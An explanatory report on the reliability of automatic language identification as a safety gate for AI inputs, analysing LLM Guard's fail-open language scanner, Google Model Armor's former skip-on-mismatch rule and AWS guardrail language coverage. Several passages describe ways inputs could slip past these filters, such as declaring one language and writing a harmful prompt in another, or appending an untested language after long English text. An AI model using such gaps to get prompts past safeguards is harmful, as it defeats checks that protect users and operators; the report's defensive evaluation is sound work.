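# Reliability of automatic language identification as a safety gate for AI inputs

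## How language identifiers work and how one becomes a safety gate

Language identification (LID) is the automatic labeling of text by language. A program called a language identifier takes a text and returns a label such as "French" or "Swahili", usually with a score. Search engines use the label to index documents, and translation services use it to pick the source language. The label can also serve as a safety gate, a check that admits an input to an AI system only if developers have tested the system for safety in that language. They test in a handful of languages, but people write to AI systems in many more, so a gate looks like an easy way to limit use to the tested ones. Whether the gate works depends on how often the identifier gets the language wrong, and on which texts.

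Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Language Identification in Texts*, trace the first working language identification program for text to the statistician Mustonen, who trained it in 1965 on 300 words each of English, Swedish and Finnish. It classified 76 percent of the test words correctly. In 1994 Cavnar and Trenkle reported 99.8 percent accuracy on 3,478 newsgroup documents in eight languages. In 2005 Paul McNamee called language identification "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction" in the title of a paper. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, take his claim to apply to lengthy documents in European languages. According to Jauhiainen and colleagues, it also assumed that each document is in only one language, that the text is of a convenient type and amount, and that there are few languages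 to choose from. Messages to a chatbot may not meet any of these assumptions.

### From text to label

A language identifier first cleans the text. Google's CLD2, as described in *Compact Language Detector 2* (Sites, 2013), lowercases letters, deletes digits, punctuation and HTML tags, and drops words such as "click" and "copyright" that appear on web pages in every language.

Next, the identifier cuts the remaining text into small pieces. Most identifiers use short overlapping runs of characters, called n-grams, instead of whole words, because some scripts put no spaces between words and finding the boundaries requires already knowing the language. CLD2 takes four letters at a time and marks where words begin and end, so "look" as a complete word counts differently from the same letters inside a longer one. Its successor, CLD3, also records each run's share of the text. Google's *Compact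 Language Detector v3 (CLD3)* gives the example of "banana", which contains four three-letter runs (ban, ana, nan, ana), so "ana" has a share of 2/4. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses subwords, the variable-length chunks into which language models divide text, and divides the same text differently for each candidate language.

The program then computes a score for every language in its label set, the fixed list of languages it can output. There are two common designs. A generative identifier holds a statistical model of each language and works out how probable the text would be under each model. Bayes' rule turns that into the probability of the language:

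P(language | text) ∝ P(text | language) × P(language)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the language before anyone has looked at the text, and it can outweigh the other terms. In an example from Dent and colleagues, English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has a prior of one in a million. Even if a text is a hundred times more probable under the rare language's model (10⁻² against 10⁻⁴), multiplying by the priors gives English the higher score, 4 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁸. Developers often avoid this by treating all languages as equally common or by adding extra examples of rare ones to the training data, but then more text in common languages is mislabeled as rare ones.

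The other design is discriminative. It learns directly to tell the languages apart, gives each label ℓ a raw score f(ℓ), and converts the raw scores with a function called softmax:

p(ℓ | text) = exp f(ℓ) / Σ exp f(ℓ′), with the sum running over the whole label set

In both designs, the final scores across the label set add up to one. They behave like probabilities up to a point, but the program always divides the full amount among the languages on its list, whatever the text is.

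The identifier returns the label with the highest score. An operator can add a confidence threshold, so that the program returns "unknown" when that score is too low. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule, with "undetermined" as the fallback. No single threshold is right for all languages. According to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), the training dataset CC-100 used 0.5 for every language and mC4 used 0.7. *FineWeb2* sets a separate threshold for each language, between 0.3 and 0.9, partly because scores tend to be lower for a language with a close relative among the identifier's labels.

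A threshold also requires meaningful scores. Franc, which identifies languages by the frequencies of three-letter sequences, covers 414 languages according to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025). It usually gives its top language a score of 1.0 and several others nearly the same score, so Kargaran and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

### The main identifiers

CLD2 uses a generative model to identify 83 languages. When only one of those languages uses a script, as with Greek or Thai, CLD2 labels the text by its script alone. Dick Sites designed it for web pages of at least 200 characters, about two sentences, and warns against using it on very short text. It accepts hints, such as the expected language or the country code in a web address, which shift the scores but don't determine the result. CLD3 replaces the statistical tables with a small neural network. It covers 107 languages and runs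 inside the Chrome browser. Its labels include Latin-letter versions of six languages usually written in another script, among them Hindi and Russian.

fastText is a general text classifier from Facebook. It adds up learned vectors for the words and character runs in a text and passes the sum through a single linear layer, which makes it very fast. fastText's *Language identification* page offers a ready-made model for 176 languages, with a compressed version of under a megabyte. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, call classifiers of this type the de facto standard for processing large text collections. OpenLID and GlotLID both use the fastText design with better training data. OpenLID keeps to openly licensed sources and covers about 200 languages. GlotLID aims for the widest possible coverage: 1,665 languages in the version its makers evaluated in 2023, and more than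 2,000 labels since.

Transformer classifiers use the same neural architecture as today's large language models. They reach high accuracy when trained for the task, but Penedo and colleagues rule them out for web-scale work as too slow and expensive. Speed and expense matter less at a gate, which handles one message at a time and usually runs before a far larger model.

Another option is to ask a large language model what language a text is in. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with GlotLID using F1, a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels, defined below. On 76 widely supported languages, the best of the four, GPT-5, scored 91.8 and GlotLID scored 93.5. On 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may well do better, but in this comparison GlotLID, a small linear classifier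 with the right training data, beat a model that needs far more computing power.

### Safety cases, declared scope and the gate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries from car-making to healthcare have adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The standard definition ties the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment", so the argument may no longer apply if the environment changes.

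*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives are the safety requirements; in the paper's sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives, and the evidence includes test results and expert consultations. The sketch also limits how far the system's capabilities may grow before the developer has to prepare a new case.

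Language is another such condition, though it is easy to leave unstated. Someone has to write or translate the test prompts for each language and judge the answers, so tests cover only some languages. According to *Section 8*, a page of outside notes on the system card (the developer's published evaluation report) for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the single-turn safety tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences among the seven languages. That is decent evidence about those seven, but the world has more than 7,000 languages, and for a request in Swahili or Tamil the result is at best a reason for hope. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 did report tests in a number of low-resource languages, meaning languages with little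 digital text available for training, but those tests measured how accurate the answers were, so they do not extend the safety evidence.

A safety case's declared scope is the set of languages for which it has evidence. A gate is software that enforces this scope by checking the identifier's label against the list of declared languages. If the label is on the list, the gate admits the input. Otherwise, it refuses the input or routes it elsewhere, for instance to a human or a more restricted system. When the identifier abstains, the operator's settings determine whether the gate fails open, letting the input through, or fails closed, stopping it.

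Every input is either inside the declared scope or outside it, and the gate treats it as one or the other. With the seven languages above as the declared scope, the possible outcomes are these:

| | Gate treats the input as inside the scope | Gate treats the input as outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Input is inside the scope** | Correct admission: a Hindi message gets the label Hindi | False rejection: a Hindi message gets the label Nepali |
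| **Input is outside the scope** | False admission: a Swahili message gets the label English | Correct rejection: a Swahili message gets the label Swahili |

Users notice a false rejection because they lose the service, and they may complain. A false admission is harder to notice because the system answers as usual, in conditions nobody has tested, and the log records the input as an ordinary English message.

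The identifier can also mislabel a message without causing the gate to make an error. If it labels a French message as English, the gate correctly admits the message because both languages are in scope. The mislabeling does harm only if a later step depends on the exact language, such as a content filter that works only in English.

### Measuring the errors

Published tests of language identifiers report four main measures, and an example shows how they relate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are in Hindi. An identifier correctly labels 900 of these as Hindi but also mislabels 90 of the other 9,000 as Hindi.

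- Precision is the share of texts with a given label that deserve it: 900 / 990, or 91 percent.
- Recall is the share of texts in a language that get its label: 900 / 1,000, or 90 percent.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 90 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of texts in all other languages that wrongly receive the label: 90 / 9,000, or 1 percent.

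If the same identifier runs on 10,000 messages of which only 100 are in Hindi, the same recall and false positive rate mean that it finds 90 of the Hindi messages and mislabels 99 of the other 9,900 as Hindi. Precision drops to 90 / 189, or 48 percent, and F1 drops with it, although the identifier has not changed. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier test by Caswell and colleagues in which a model with a median F1 of 98 percent on benchmark data produced text collections with a median precision of 5 percent on the real web. Fedorova and colleagues recommend comparing identifiers by recall and false positive rate, which do not depend on the mix of languages.

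False positive rate and recall also correspond most directly to the gate's errors. If the declared scope is a single language and the gate uses no threshold, the false positive rate is the share of out-of-scope messages that the gate admits, and one minus recall is the share of in-scope messages that it rejects. If the scope includes several languages, such as Hindi and French, some of the false positives for Hindi are French messages, which the gate should admit anyway. Adding up the rates for individual labels therefore overstates how many messages the gate wrongly admits. Measuring the gate's errors requires counting only the out-of-scope messages labeled as in-scope languages and the in-scope messages labeled as out-of-scope ones. Published tests, which mostly average over labels, seldom do this.

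### Built for sorting web text

Researchers built most of these programs to sort web pages into training data for language models. Penedo and colleagues list the program used for each dataset: CLD3 for mC4, fastText's own model for CC-100 and CulturaX, OpenLID for HPLT, and GlotLID for their own FineWeb2. Kargaran and colleagues name corpus creation as GlotLID's main use.

When a language identifier sorts training data, a wrong label puts a document in the wrong language's dataset. This adds noise, some of which later filters remove. Because the purpose of the data is to train a good model, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on the documents each identifier selected at various confidence thresholds, then compared how well the models performed. For Swahili, the best threshold discarded almost 65 percent of the documents labeled Swahili.

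That trade-off is sensible for a training set, because the remaining text is cleaner and nobody is waiting for the discarded pages. A gate, however, uses each label to decide whether the safety evidence applies to a single input, so errors can't average out over a large collection. If Swahili were in the declared scope and its users' messages scored like those web pages, a gate with the same threshold would abstain on nearly two thirds of the messages for which Swahili was the best guess. Good results in corpus building are therefore fairly weak evidence of how well an identifier will work as a gate. A closer precedent is the identifier Beesley wrote in the 1980s to route documents to the right machine translation system, as Jauhiainen and colleagues describe. In that setting, though, somebody would notice a misrouted document because its translation would be garbled.

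### Languages missing from the label set

A language identifier can output only the labels in its set. Meister and colleagues call this closed-set identification. A text in a language outside the set gets a wrong label, or no label if the identifier has a threshold and the score falls below it.

Dent and colleagues report that none of the leading language identifiers includes Louisiana Creole, which has a few thousand speakers and an active online revival movement. Social media platforms that translate posts automatically often mistake it for French. When the researchers entered a Louisiana Creole sentence meaning "I just made this example to show why it does not work" into Google Translate, it detected Bambara, a West African language, and produced a translation with a stray reference to coffee. A gate with French in its declared scope and Bambara outside it would admit Louisiana Creole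 when it is labeled French and reject it, correctly but only by luck, when it is labeled Bambara.

Identifiers commonly mistake an unlisted language for a listed relative, such as Louisiana Creole for French. This is called the "out-of-model cousin" error. Unlisted text can also end up under the label of an unrelated language. Fedorova and colleagues describe "trash bin" languages, labels that collect computer code, broken characters and many unlisted languages. In the HPLT 3.0 dataset, the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of northern Italy. Some labels could still fill up with such material even though the dataset's developers had applied a threshold of 0.5 and separate filters for text that was not language.

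One partial remedy is to add special labels. OpenLID-v3 has a "not-a-language" label, and GlotLID has labels for common kinds of noise and for scripts it does not support. For an identifier to abstain, the operator usually has to add a threshold and decide what happens to texts that score below it. Tichý and Libovický (2026) point out in *CHALIS* that fastText, OpenLID, GlotLID and CLD3 all return exactly one label for every text. Another partial remedy is a longer list of languages. Kargaran and colleagues report reasonable performance for only 1,665 languages, but their program always chooses among all 1,832 it was trained on, so a text in one of the weaker languages can get its own label instead of that of a better-known related language.

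A gate's identifier needs labels for many more languages than the declared scope includes. An identifier trained on only the seven languages with safety evidence would give every Swahili message one of those seven labels, and without a threshold the gate would never reject anything.

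## LLM Guard's language scanner: a gate that passes what it cannot identify

LLM Guard is an open-source toolkit of checks that developers place between users and a language model. In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt counts 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for the model's answers. To use the language scanner, the developer lists the valid languages. A classifier then labels each prompt with a language, and the prompt passes if its label is on the list.

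Nobody maintains LLM Guard any more. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, the company behind it, and the code was archived in July 2026, according to a blog post by Ben at the software vendor Grepture. The last release was in May 2025. But the scanner's rules are short and public, and the network company F5 sells a product with a similar check for the same languages.

Protect AI's *Language Scanner* describes two attacks that the scanner should stop. One is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, written in a language such as Japanese. The other is a prompt overloaded with code or special characters. In a safety case, the scanner would have the broader purpose of keeping all users, most of whom mean no harm, within the tested languages.

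### How the scanner decides

The scanner returns a verdict (valid or not) and a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk). It identifies languages with a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, that a developer called papluca trained for the task. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, the scanner appeared on October 14, 2023, switched to a second identifier on November 9, and switched to this one, its third, on November 15. After each switch, the gate's errors had to be measured again. Since April 2024 the toolkit has fixed the version of each model it uses, so measurements stay valid for longer.

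Developers can choose between two modes. In full-text mode, which the documented example uses, the classifier labels the whole prompt at once. In sentence mode, added in early 2024, it labels each sentence separately, which Protect AI describes as more accurate but slower. Protect AI doesn't document how the scanner combines the sentence labels. Presumably one sentence in a language that isn't on the allowed list is enough to fail the prompt.

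In full-text mode, the scanner may miss a change of language late in a long prompt. Since November 2023, LLM Guard has cut prompts to the maximum length its models can read. If the language scanner does this too, a prompt could open with a long English passage, switch to Swahili and still be labeled English, because the classifier would never see the Swahili. Sentence mode should avoid this problem, but it gives the classifier less text for each decision. F5's *Language Identification* reports that F5's own classifier is about 76 percent accurate on inputs of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words), 96 percent on six to ten, and 99 percent on longer inputs. If LLM Guard's classifier behaves similarly, it will be less reliable on very short sentences such as "Yes, please."

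The scanner's most important rule is that it fails open when it is uncertain. If no language scores above the confidence threshold, it returns the prompt as valid, with a risk score of 0. The documentation doesn't give the threshold's default value, so a developer has to look in the code to find it. The 0 may be out of date, since the last release changed how the toolkit calculates risk scores, but for a gate the score matters less than whether the prompt is returned as valid.

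The rule can be written out. Let V be the list of valid languages, t the threshold and p(ℓ) the classifier's score for language ℓ. The scores add up to one, so if t is at least 0.5, no more than one language can exceed it. The two kinds of gate then work as follows:

- LLM Guard rejects a prompt only if p(ℓ) > t for some language ℓ outside V.
- A gate that fails closed admits a prompt only if p(ℓ) > t for some language ℓ in V.

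Suppose V contains only English, t is 0.6, and a prompt scores 0.45 for English, 0.40 for German and 0.15 for Dutch. LLM Guard admits the prompt because no other language scores above 0.6. A gate that fails closed would block it because English also scores below 0.6. A safety case needs positive evidence that the input is in a tested language, but LLM Guard checks only that there is no strong evidence that it is in another language.

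Raising the threshold therefore lets more prompts through, even though operators usually raise a threshold to make a check stricter. For example, a French prompt that scores 0.85 for French fails when t is 0.6 and passes when t is 0.9.

Failing open, which here means passing prompts whose language the scanner cannot identify, is a defensible choice for a tool meant to stop attackers. A short English message such as "ok thx" may not give the classifier enough text to reach any threshold, and refusing such messages would annoy many users. LLM Guard also runs other scanners on the same prompt, including one for attempts to hijack the model's instructions, so a prompt that passes the language check can still fail another. Failing open is less defensible against the second of the two attacks, because a prompt stuffed with special characters may not look like any language and would then pass the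 language check as valid.

### Twenty languages

According to the documentation, the scanner supports 22 languages, but the list that follows has only 20: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. The page for the scanner that checks the model's answers has the same mismatch. F5 lists the same 20 languages for its product but doesn't mention the figure of 22.

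The discrepancy is probably a slip, but an operator needs to know the exact label set. The list includes six of the seven languages in which Anthropic ran its single-turn safety tests on Claude Mythos Preview, but not Korean. According to a comment in the example code, developers should add other language codes as needed, but adding the code for Korean would change only the list of valid languages, not the classifier's label set. Because the classifier still couldn't identify Korean, a Korean prompt might be labeled Chinese and pass, be labeled Japanese and fail, or get no label and pass.

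### Three prompts through an English-only gate

Suppose a developer has safety evidence only for English and so lists English as the only valid language. Three users send prompts, one each in English, French and Icelandic. French is one of the 20 languages, but Icelandic isn't. The table shows the outcome for each prompt, depending on which language, if any, scores above the threshold. All nine outcomes are inferred from the documented rules rather than measured.

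| Prompt | English scores above the threshold | Another listed language does | No language does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | Correct admission | False rejection | Correct admission, though the gate has not identified the language |
| **French** | False admission | Correct rejection | False admission |
| **Icelandic** | False admission | Correct rejection, under a wrong label | False admission |

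A good classifier will nearly always produce the correct outcome for the English and French prompts. The French prompt should get a high score for French, and the gate will stop it. The classifier has no label for Icelandic, so the gate stops the Icelandic prompt only if the classifier gives a high score to another disallowed language, such as German. If all the scores are low, as they should be in this case, the prompt goes through.

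We can't tell from the rules how often each of these happens. An "out-of-model cousin" error is a real possibility for Icelandic, since its relatives English, German and Dutch are on the list. English matters most here, because an Icelandic prompt confidently labeled as English would pass even if the gate failed closed. Changing the rule for uncertain cases would fix the last column of the table but leave the first unchanged.

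A second check on the model's answer adds less protection than an independent check would, because Protect AI's *Language Scanner* for outputs uses the same classifier and also passes text it can't identify. If the model answers the Icelandic prompt in Icelandic, the output scanner is likely to make the same mistake as the input scanner. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often both checks fail.

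A check can also end without a decision if it times out. When developers run LLM Guard as a separate service, a prompt scan times out after 10 seconds by default, according to Protect AI's *API* page. The page doesn't specify whether the prompt passes after a timeout. That probably depends on how the developer's application handles the error, so an operator would have to test it.

### Accuracy on supported languages

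The benchmarks in Protect AI's documentation for the scanner measure only speed. On an ordinary cloud server without a graphics processor, the scanner averaged 243 milliseconds to check a fairly long prompt. With a graphics processor and an optimized version of the model, it took about 8 milliseconds.

NVIDIA's *Content Safety* gives accuracy figures for a different identifier, a fastText model in its NeMo Guardrails library that takes about 12 microseconds per request. The model correctly labeled 99.71 percent of 40,500 texts in a dataset from papluca, who also published LLM Guard's classifier, and 99.35 percent of 336,283 texts in NVIDIA's own safety dataset. It mislabeled roughly 120 texts in the first test and 2,200 in the second.

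It would be easy to read such figures as the error rate of a gate. Suppose that LLM Guard's classifier also reached 99.35 percent, in a test on its 20 languages, and that the English-only gate received 10,000 prompts: 9,000 in English, 500 in French and 500 in Icelandic. About three of the French prompts would get a wrong label. For the Icelandic prompts, the test result is compatible with any number of false admissions from 0 to 500. The test measured

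P(correct label | the language is in the label set)

and the operator needs to know

P(admission | the language is outside the label set).

The test contains no text from the second group, so even a perfect score wouldn't measure that probability, and neither would adding more texts in the same 20 languages. Measuring it requires running the gate on Icelandic and every other unlisted language that users are likely to write in.

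Accuracy on French also doesn't fully determine how many French prompts get through. A test normally counts a French text as correct if French gets the highest score, however low, but LLM Guard would admit the same text if that score fell below the threshold. The relevant measurement is the share of French prompts that the whole gate admits at the operator's threshold.

NVIDIA can tolerate these gaps because NeMo Guardrails doesn't use the detected language to decide which prompts to admit. A separate content safety model makes that decision. If it blocks a prompt, the library uses the detected language to choose among nine language versions of the refusal "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." An Icelandic user gets the English version, which is the fallback. The worst result of a wrong language label is a refusal that the user can't read. However, the content safety model still has to classify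 an Icelandic prompt correctly, so it matters which languages that model was tested in.

### Other ways to handle an unidentified prompt

F5's gate keeps more information than LLM Guard's. When no language reaches the threshold (0.5 by default), it tags the prompt "unknown", so an operator can count the unidentified prompts afterwards, which would be hard to do from a score of 0. The gate also splits long prompts into chunks of 128 tokens by default, and every language it detects must be on the operator's list. In principle, this catches the Swahili passage after a long English opening. F5 doesn't make clear whether an "unknown" prompt fails the check. The gate rejects nothing until the operator turns on rejection and supplies a list of languages.

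Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, lets developers choose what happens when language detection fails. Its *LanguageDetector* uses a large language model to identify the language. If the request to the model fails, the "warn" setting logs the failure and treats the text as being in a permitted language, while "strict" stops processing. Developers can also set the detector to block text in other languages, translate it, log a warning or only record the language. A large language model isn't limited to 20 labels, so it can return a label such as "Icelandic".

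However, the "strict" setting covers only failed requests, not low-confidence answers. The detector acts only on answers above a separate confidence threshold. Read literally, this means that if the threshold is 0.8 and the model identifies a prompt as Icelandic with a confidence of 0.7, the prompt goes through even when the developer has chosen both "strict" and "block". Detection also requires a minimum text length, and shorter messages presumably pass unchecked. A developer could truthfully describe this gate as failing closed and still admit most of the inputs that LLM Guard would admit.

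Defaults matter because many developers never change them. Apache APISIX's *ai lakera guard* describes a gateway plugin that sends prompts to a commercial safety filter and passes any request it can't inspect unless the operator changes a setting. The check is unrelated to language, but the plugin's designers made the same choice as Protect AI.

Apple's Foundation Models framework, which lets apps use the language model built into Apple devices, by contrast returns an error when it meets an unsupported language or locale (the device's language and region setting). In the developer forum thread *Erorr*, an Apple engineer explains that the framework supports the same languages as Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. Apple introduced new error types in June 2026, according to its *Foundation Models updates*, so the wording may have changed since. The app has to handle the error,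 and the developer at least finds out that something went wrong.

Failing closed can also block legitimate use. In another forum thread, *Apple Intelligence language*, a developer reports that setting a device to Catalan turns Apple Intelligence off, so the developer's app can't use the model even for prompts in English. The check relies on the device's language, which is a poor guide to what a bilingual person will type. It can also let unsupported languages through. Another user in the thread switched a phone from Spanish to Catalan and found that the feature stayed on long enough to correctly answer a question in Catalan before it shut off.

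## Google Model Armor: when the detected and declared languages disagreed

LLM Guard's scanner admits or rejects a prompt based on its language. Model Armor, a commercial filter that Google Cloud introduced in February 2025, uses the language to help screen the prompt for harmful content. A wrong language label can therefore weaken the screening, and until February 27, 2026, it could stop the screening.

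According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, an application sends Model Armor each prompt before it reaches the language model and each answer before it reaches the user. Separate filters check for harmful content (such as hate speech and dangerous instructions), personal data, malicious links, and attempts to override the model's instructions or get around its safety training. Model Armor returns a verdict, but the application, or the service that connects it to Model Armor, has to block the content.

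### The language settings

Developers can turn on multi-language detection for a single request or in a template, which is a saved set of filter settings. The caller can also declare the language of the text in the request's optional source-language field, using an ISO 639 code such as "pt" for Portuguese. If the field is empty, Model Armor detects the language automatically. If it is filled in, Model Armor "relies solely on the specified language", according to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*.

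Google recommends declaring the language for more accurate results, but the language code is easy to get wrong. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* uses "jp", apparently for Japanese. That is Japan's country code, and the language code is "ja". Google doesn't explain there what Model Armor does with a nonstandard language code.

The language matters partly because Model Armor translates. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) list improvements to "the translation process" for non-English requests in an entry for March 5, 2026, but don't describe the process. Presumably Model Armor translates the text into English and at least some of the filters run on the translation. If so, translating from the wrong source language could give the filters garbled text, much as Google Translate produced nonsense when it mistook Louisiana Creole for Bambara. Confusing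 two languages could therefore matter even if Google has tested the filters in both, as it has with French and English.

In June 2025, Google Cloud listed nine languages in which it had tested the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Google added that the filters can work in other languages, but "the quality of results might vary". It has since replaced the prompt-attack filter more than once, and its release notes for the new versions don't mention languages. A developer who relies on the list in a safety case would need to check whether it still applies to the version in use.

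The list also doesn't apply everywhere. Some customers require Google to process their data within a particular country. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists eight regions, including Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, where these customers can't use multi-language detection. In June 2026, *Feature availability by region* described the two filters as supporting only English in regions with this restriction. A company in Tokyo with this requirement could therefore have found that filters tested in Japanese didn't support Japanese for its users. Since August 2026, customers have been able to lift the restriction by letting Google process the data elsewhere.

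### The change of February 27, 2026

Before the change, Model Armor detected the language even when the caller had declared one, and skipped screening the request if the two languages differed.

Since the change, Model Armor has used the declared language to evaluate both the request and the model's answer, and no longer tries to detect the language itself. Callers who leave the field empty still depend on automatic detection. Bifrost, a gateway that connects applications to AI services, is one such caller because it sends Model Armor only the text, with no language settings for the individual request.

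Developers may not have known about the old comparison. In January 2026, the instructions for multi-language detection in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* recommended declaring the language but didn't mention that Model Armor would skip the request after a mismatch. The sample already used the language code "jp". If Model Armor compared the codes literally, copying the sample would have caused a mismatch on every Japanese prompt that the identifier correctly labeled "ja". Google may well have treated the two codes as equivalent, but this isn't clear from the instructions.

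### What "skipped" meant

The release note doesn't explain what happened to a skipped request. Elsewhere, Google uses "skipped" for content that Model Armor doesn't screen. Since September 2025, for example, Model Armor has skipped files and text larger than 4 MB, and Google doesn't charge for skipped data. Google Cloud's reference page for Model Armor results, *SanitizationResult*, also lists a "skipped" status for filters that didn't run. So after a language mismatch, some or all of the filters probably didn't run.

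It is less clear whether every filter stopped. A check for malicious links, for instance, doesn't depend on whether the surrounding text is in Portuguese. The reference page lists server errors and permission problems as possible reasons for skipping a filter and doesn't mention language.

Google also doesn't specify whether a skipped prompt went on to the language model. That probably depended on the application, which had two fields to read:

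- The match state reports whether any filter found a problem. "No match found" means, in Google's definition, that the input passed all filters.
- The invocation result reports whether the filters ran. It is "success" if all of them did, "partial" if some did not, and "failure" if none did.

If a mismatch stopped every filter and Model Armor returned a result in this format, the invocation result would have been "failure". The match state would presumably have been "no match found", because no filter had run. An application that read only the match state would have failed open, as LLM Guard does, by sending the unscreened prompt to the model. Also requiring the invocation result to be "success" would have stopped the prompt. If only some of the filters stopped, Google Cloud's option to ignore partial failures might have hidden the problem.

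The release note therefore supports the claim that a language mismatch could suspend screening. It doesn't establish that unscreened prompts reached a model or give the number of requests the rule affected.

### What each rule depends on

Under the old rule, the language the caller declared had to match the one the identifier detected. Now the caller only has to declare the right language. A third option, which Google doesn't offer as a setting, is to screen the text under both languages whenever they differ and block it if either screening finds a problem. The table shows how each option handles a message in Portuguese.

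| Declared language | Detected language | Old rule | New rule | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Portuguese | Screens as Portuguese | Screens as Portuguese | Screens as Portuguese |
| Portuguese | Spanish | Skips | Screens as Portuguese | Screens as Portuguese and as Spanish |
| Spanish | Portuguese | Skips | Screens as Spanish | Screens as Spanish and as Portuguese |
| Spanish | Spanish | Screens as Spanish | Screens as Spanish | Screens as Spanish |

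As an invented example, suppose an application for the Brazilian market declares Portuguese on every request. Of 10,000 messages, 9,800 are in Portuguese and 200 in Spanish, and the identifier mislabels 3 percent of the messages in each language.

Under the old rule, Model Armor skips 294 Portuguese messages because the identifier mislabels them, although the application declared them correctly. It also skips the 194 Spanish messages that the identifier labels correctly. The other six Spanish messages are either skipped or screened as Portuguese, depending on which wrong label they get. In all, 494 messages get no screening in their own language. That number falls to 200, all Spanish, under the new rule, and to six with screening under both languages.

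More generally, let a be the share of messages that the caller declares wrongly and e the share that the identifier mislabels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of messages that get no screening in their own language is:

- a + e − ae under the old rule
- a under the new rule
- ae with screening under both languages

By this measure, the new rule is never worse than the old one, and it is better whenever the identifier mislabels correctly declared messages. It is most useful when the caller knows more about the language than the identifier can infer from the text. For example, if a user chooses Portuguese from a menu and then types "ok", the menu choice is better evidence of the language than the message.

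The old rule's one advantage is that a disagreement serves as a warning. If the Brazilian application blocked every request that Model Armor skipped, at most six Spanish messages would reach the model after screening in the wrong language. Under the new rule, all 200 could, if the filters found nothing wrong with them. But blocking skipped requests under the old rule would also wrongly reject 294 Portuguese messages, or 3 percent of them, and letting them through would remove the advantage. The 200 Spanish messages also wouldn't necessarily all be failures under the new rule, since the languages are close and screening Spanish as Portuguese may work tolerably well.

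An attacker could have exploited the old rule in an application that let skipped requests through. Many applications take the declared language from something the user controls, such as a menu or a browser setting. A user could have chosen French and written a harmful prompt in English, and Model Armor would have skipped it. Under the new rule, Model Armor would screen the English prompt as French, though a developer would have to test how well the filters work in that case.

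Callers can also declare the wrong language by mistake. An application that always declares its market's main language will mislabel text from every user who writes in another language. Applications also need to declare the language of the model's answers separately. If a user asks in English for a translation into Korean, and the application reuses "English" when it sends the answer for screening, Model Armor will evaluate Korean text as English. Under the old rule, it would probably have skipped the answer because of the mismatch, which is not much better.

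A safety case that relies on Model Armor with declared languages must therefore state the assumption that the application declares them correctly. An operator can check this by comparing a sample of messages with their declared languages.

### Screening under both languages

Developers can build the third option themselves by sending each text twice, once with the declared language and once with the language field empty so that Model Armor detects the language. The application then blocks the text if either screening finds a match or fails to run.

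This roughly doubles the cost, because Google charges by the amount of text it screens. It also gives the filters two chances to flag a harmless message. If each screening wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the two together wrongly flag between 1 and 2 percent, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

Sending only the disputed messages twice would be much cheaper, since they make up about 5 percent of the traffic in the Brazilian example. But the documented results don't include the detected language, so an application can't tell from them when Model Armor would have disagreed with the declaration. The developer would have to run a separate language identifier to find out.

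The figure of six failures in 10,000 is also optimistic, because the two errors are often not independent. A second screening helps only when the identifier detects the correct language after the caller has declared the wrong one. Suppose the 200 messages were in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, and the identifier labeled all of them Portuguese. The declared and detected languages would agree, so all three rules would screen the messages as Portuguese.

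### Amazon's warning about unsupported languages

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar product called Bedrock Guardrails and is blunter than Google about its limits. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS warns that guardrails are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use. Google's statement that quality "might vary" leaves open the possibility that a filter works well in Swahili or Tamil.

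AWS also distinguishes two levels of support. It has tuned and tested the underlying models for "optimized and supported" languages, but only tested them for "supported" ones. In the product's Standard tier, the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks cover 84 languages and written variants (AWS counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately, for example). Only 17 of these are optimized, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, while the rest, such as Swahili, Tamil and Icelandic, are only supported.

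For a safety case, this is more useful than a single list, but it is still weak evidence. AWS doesn't give accuracy figures on the page for either level, so a customer can't tell whether the filters perform worse in Icelandic than in French, or by how much. The filters may also perform poorly even in a language that has been tested.

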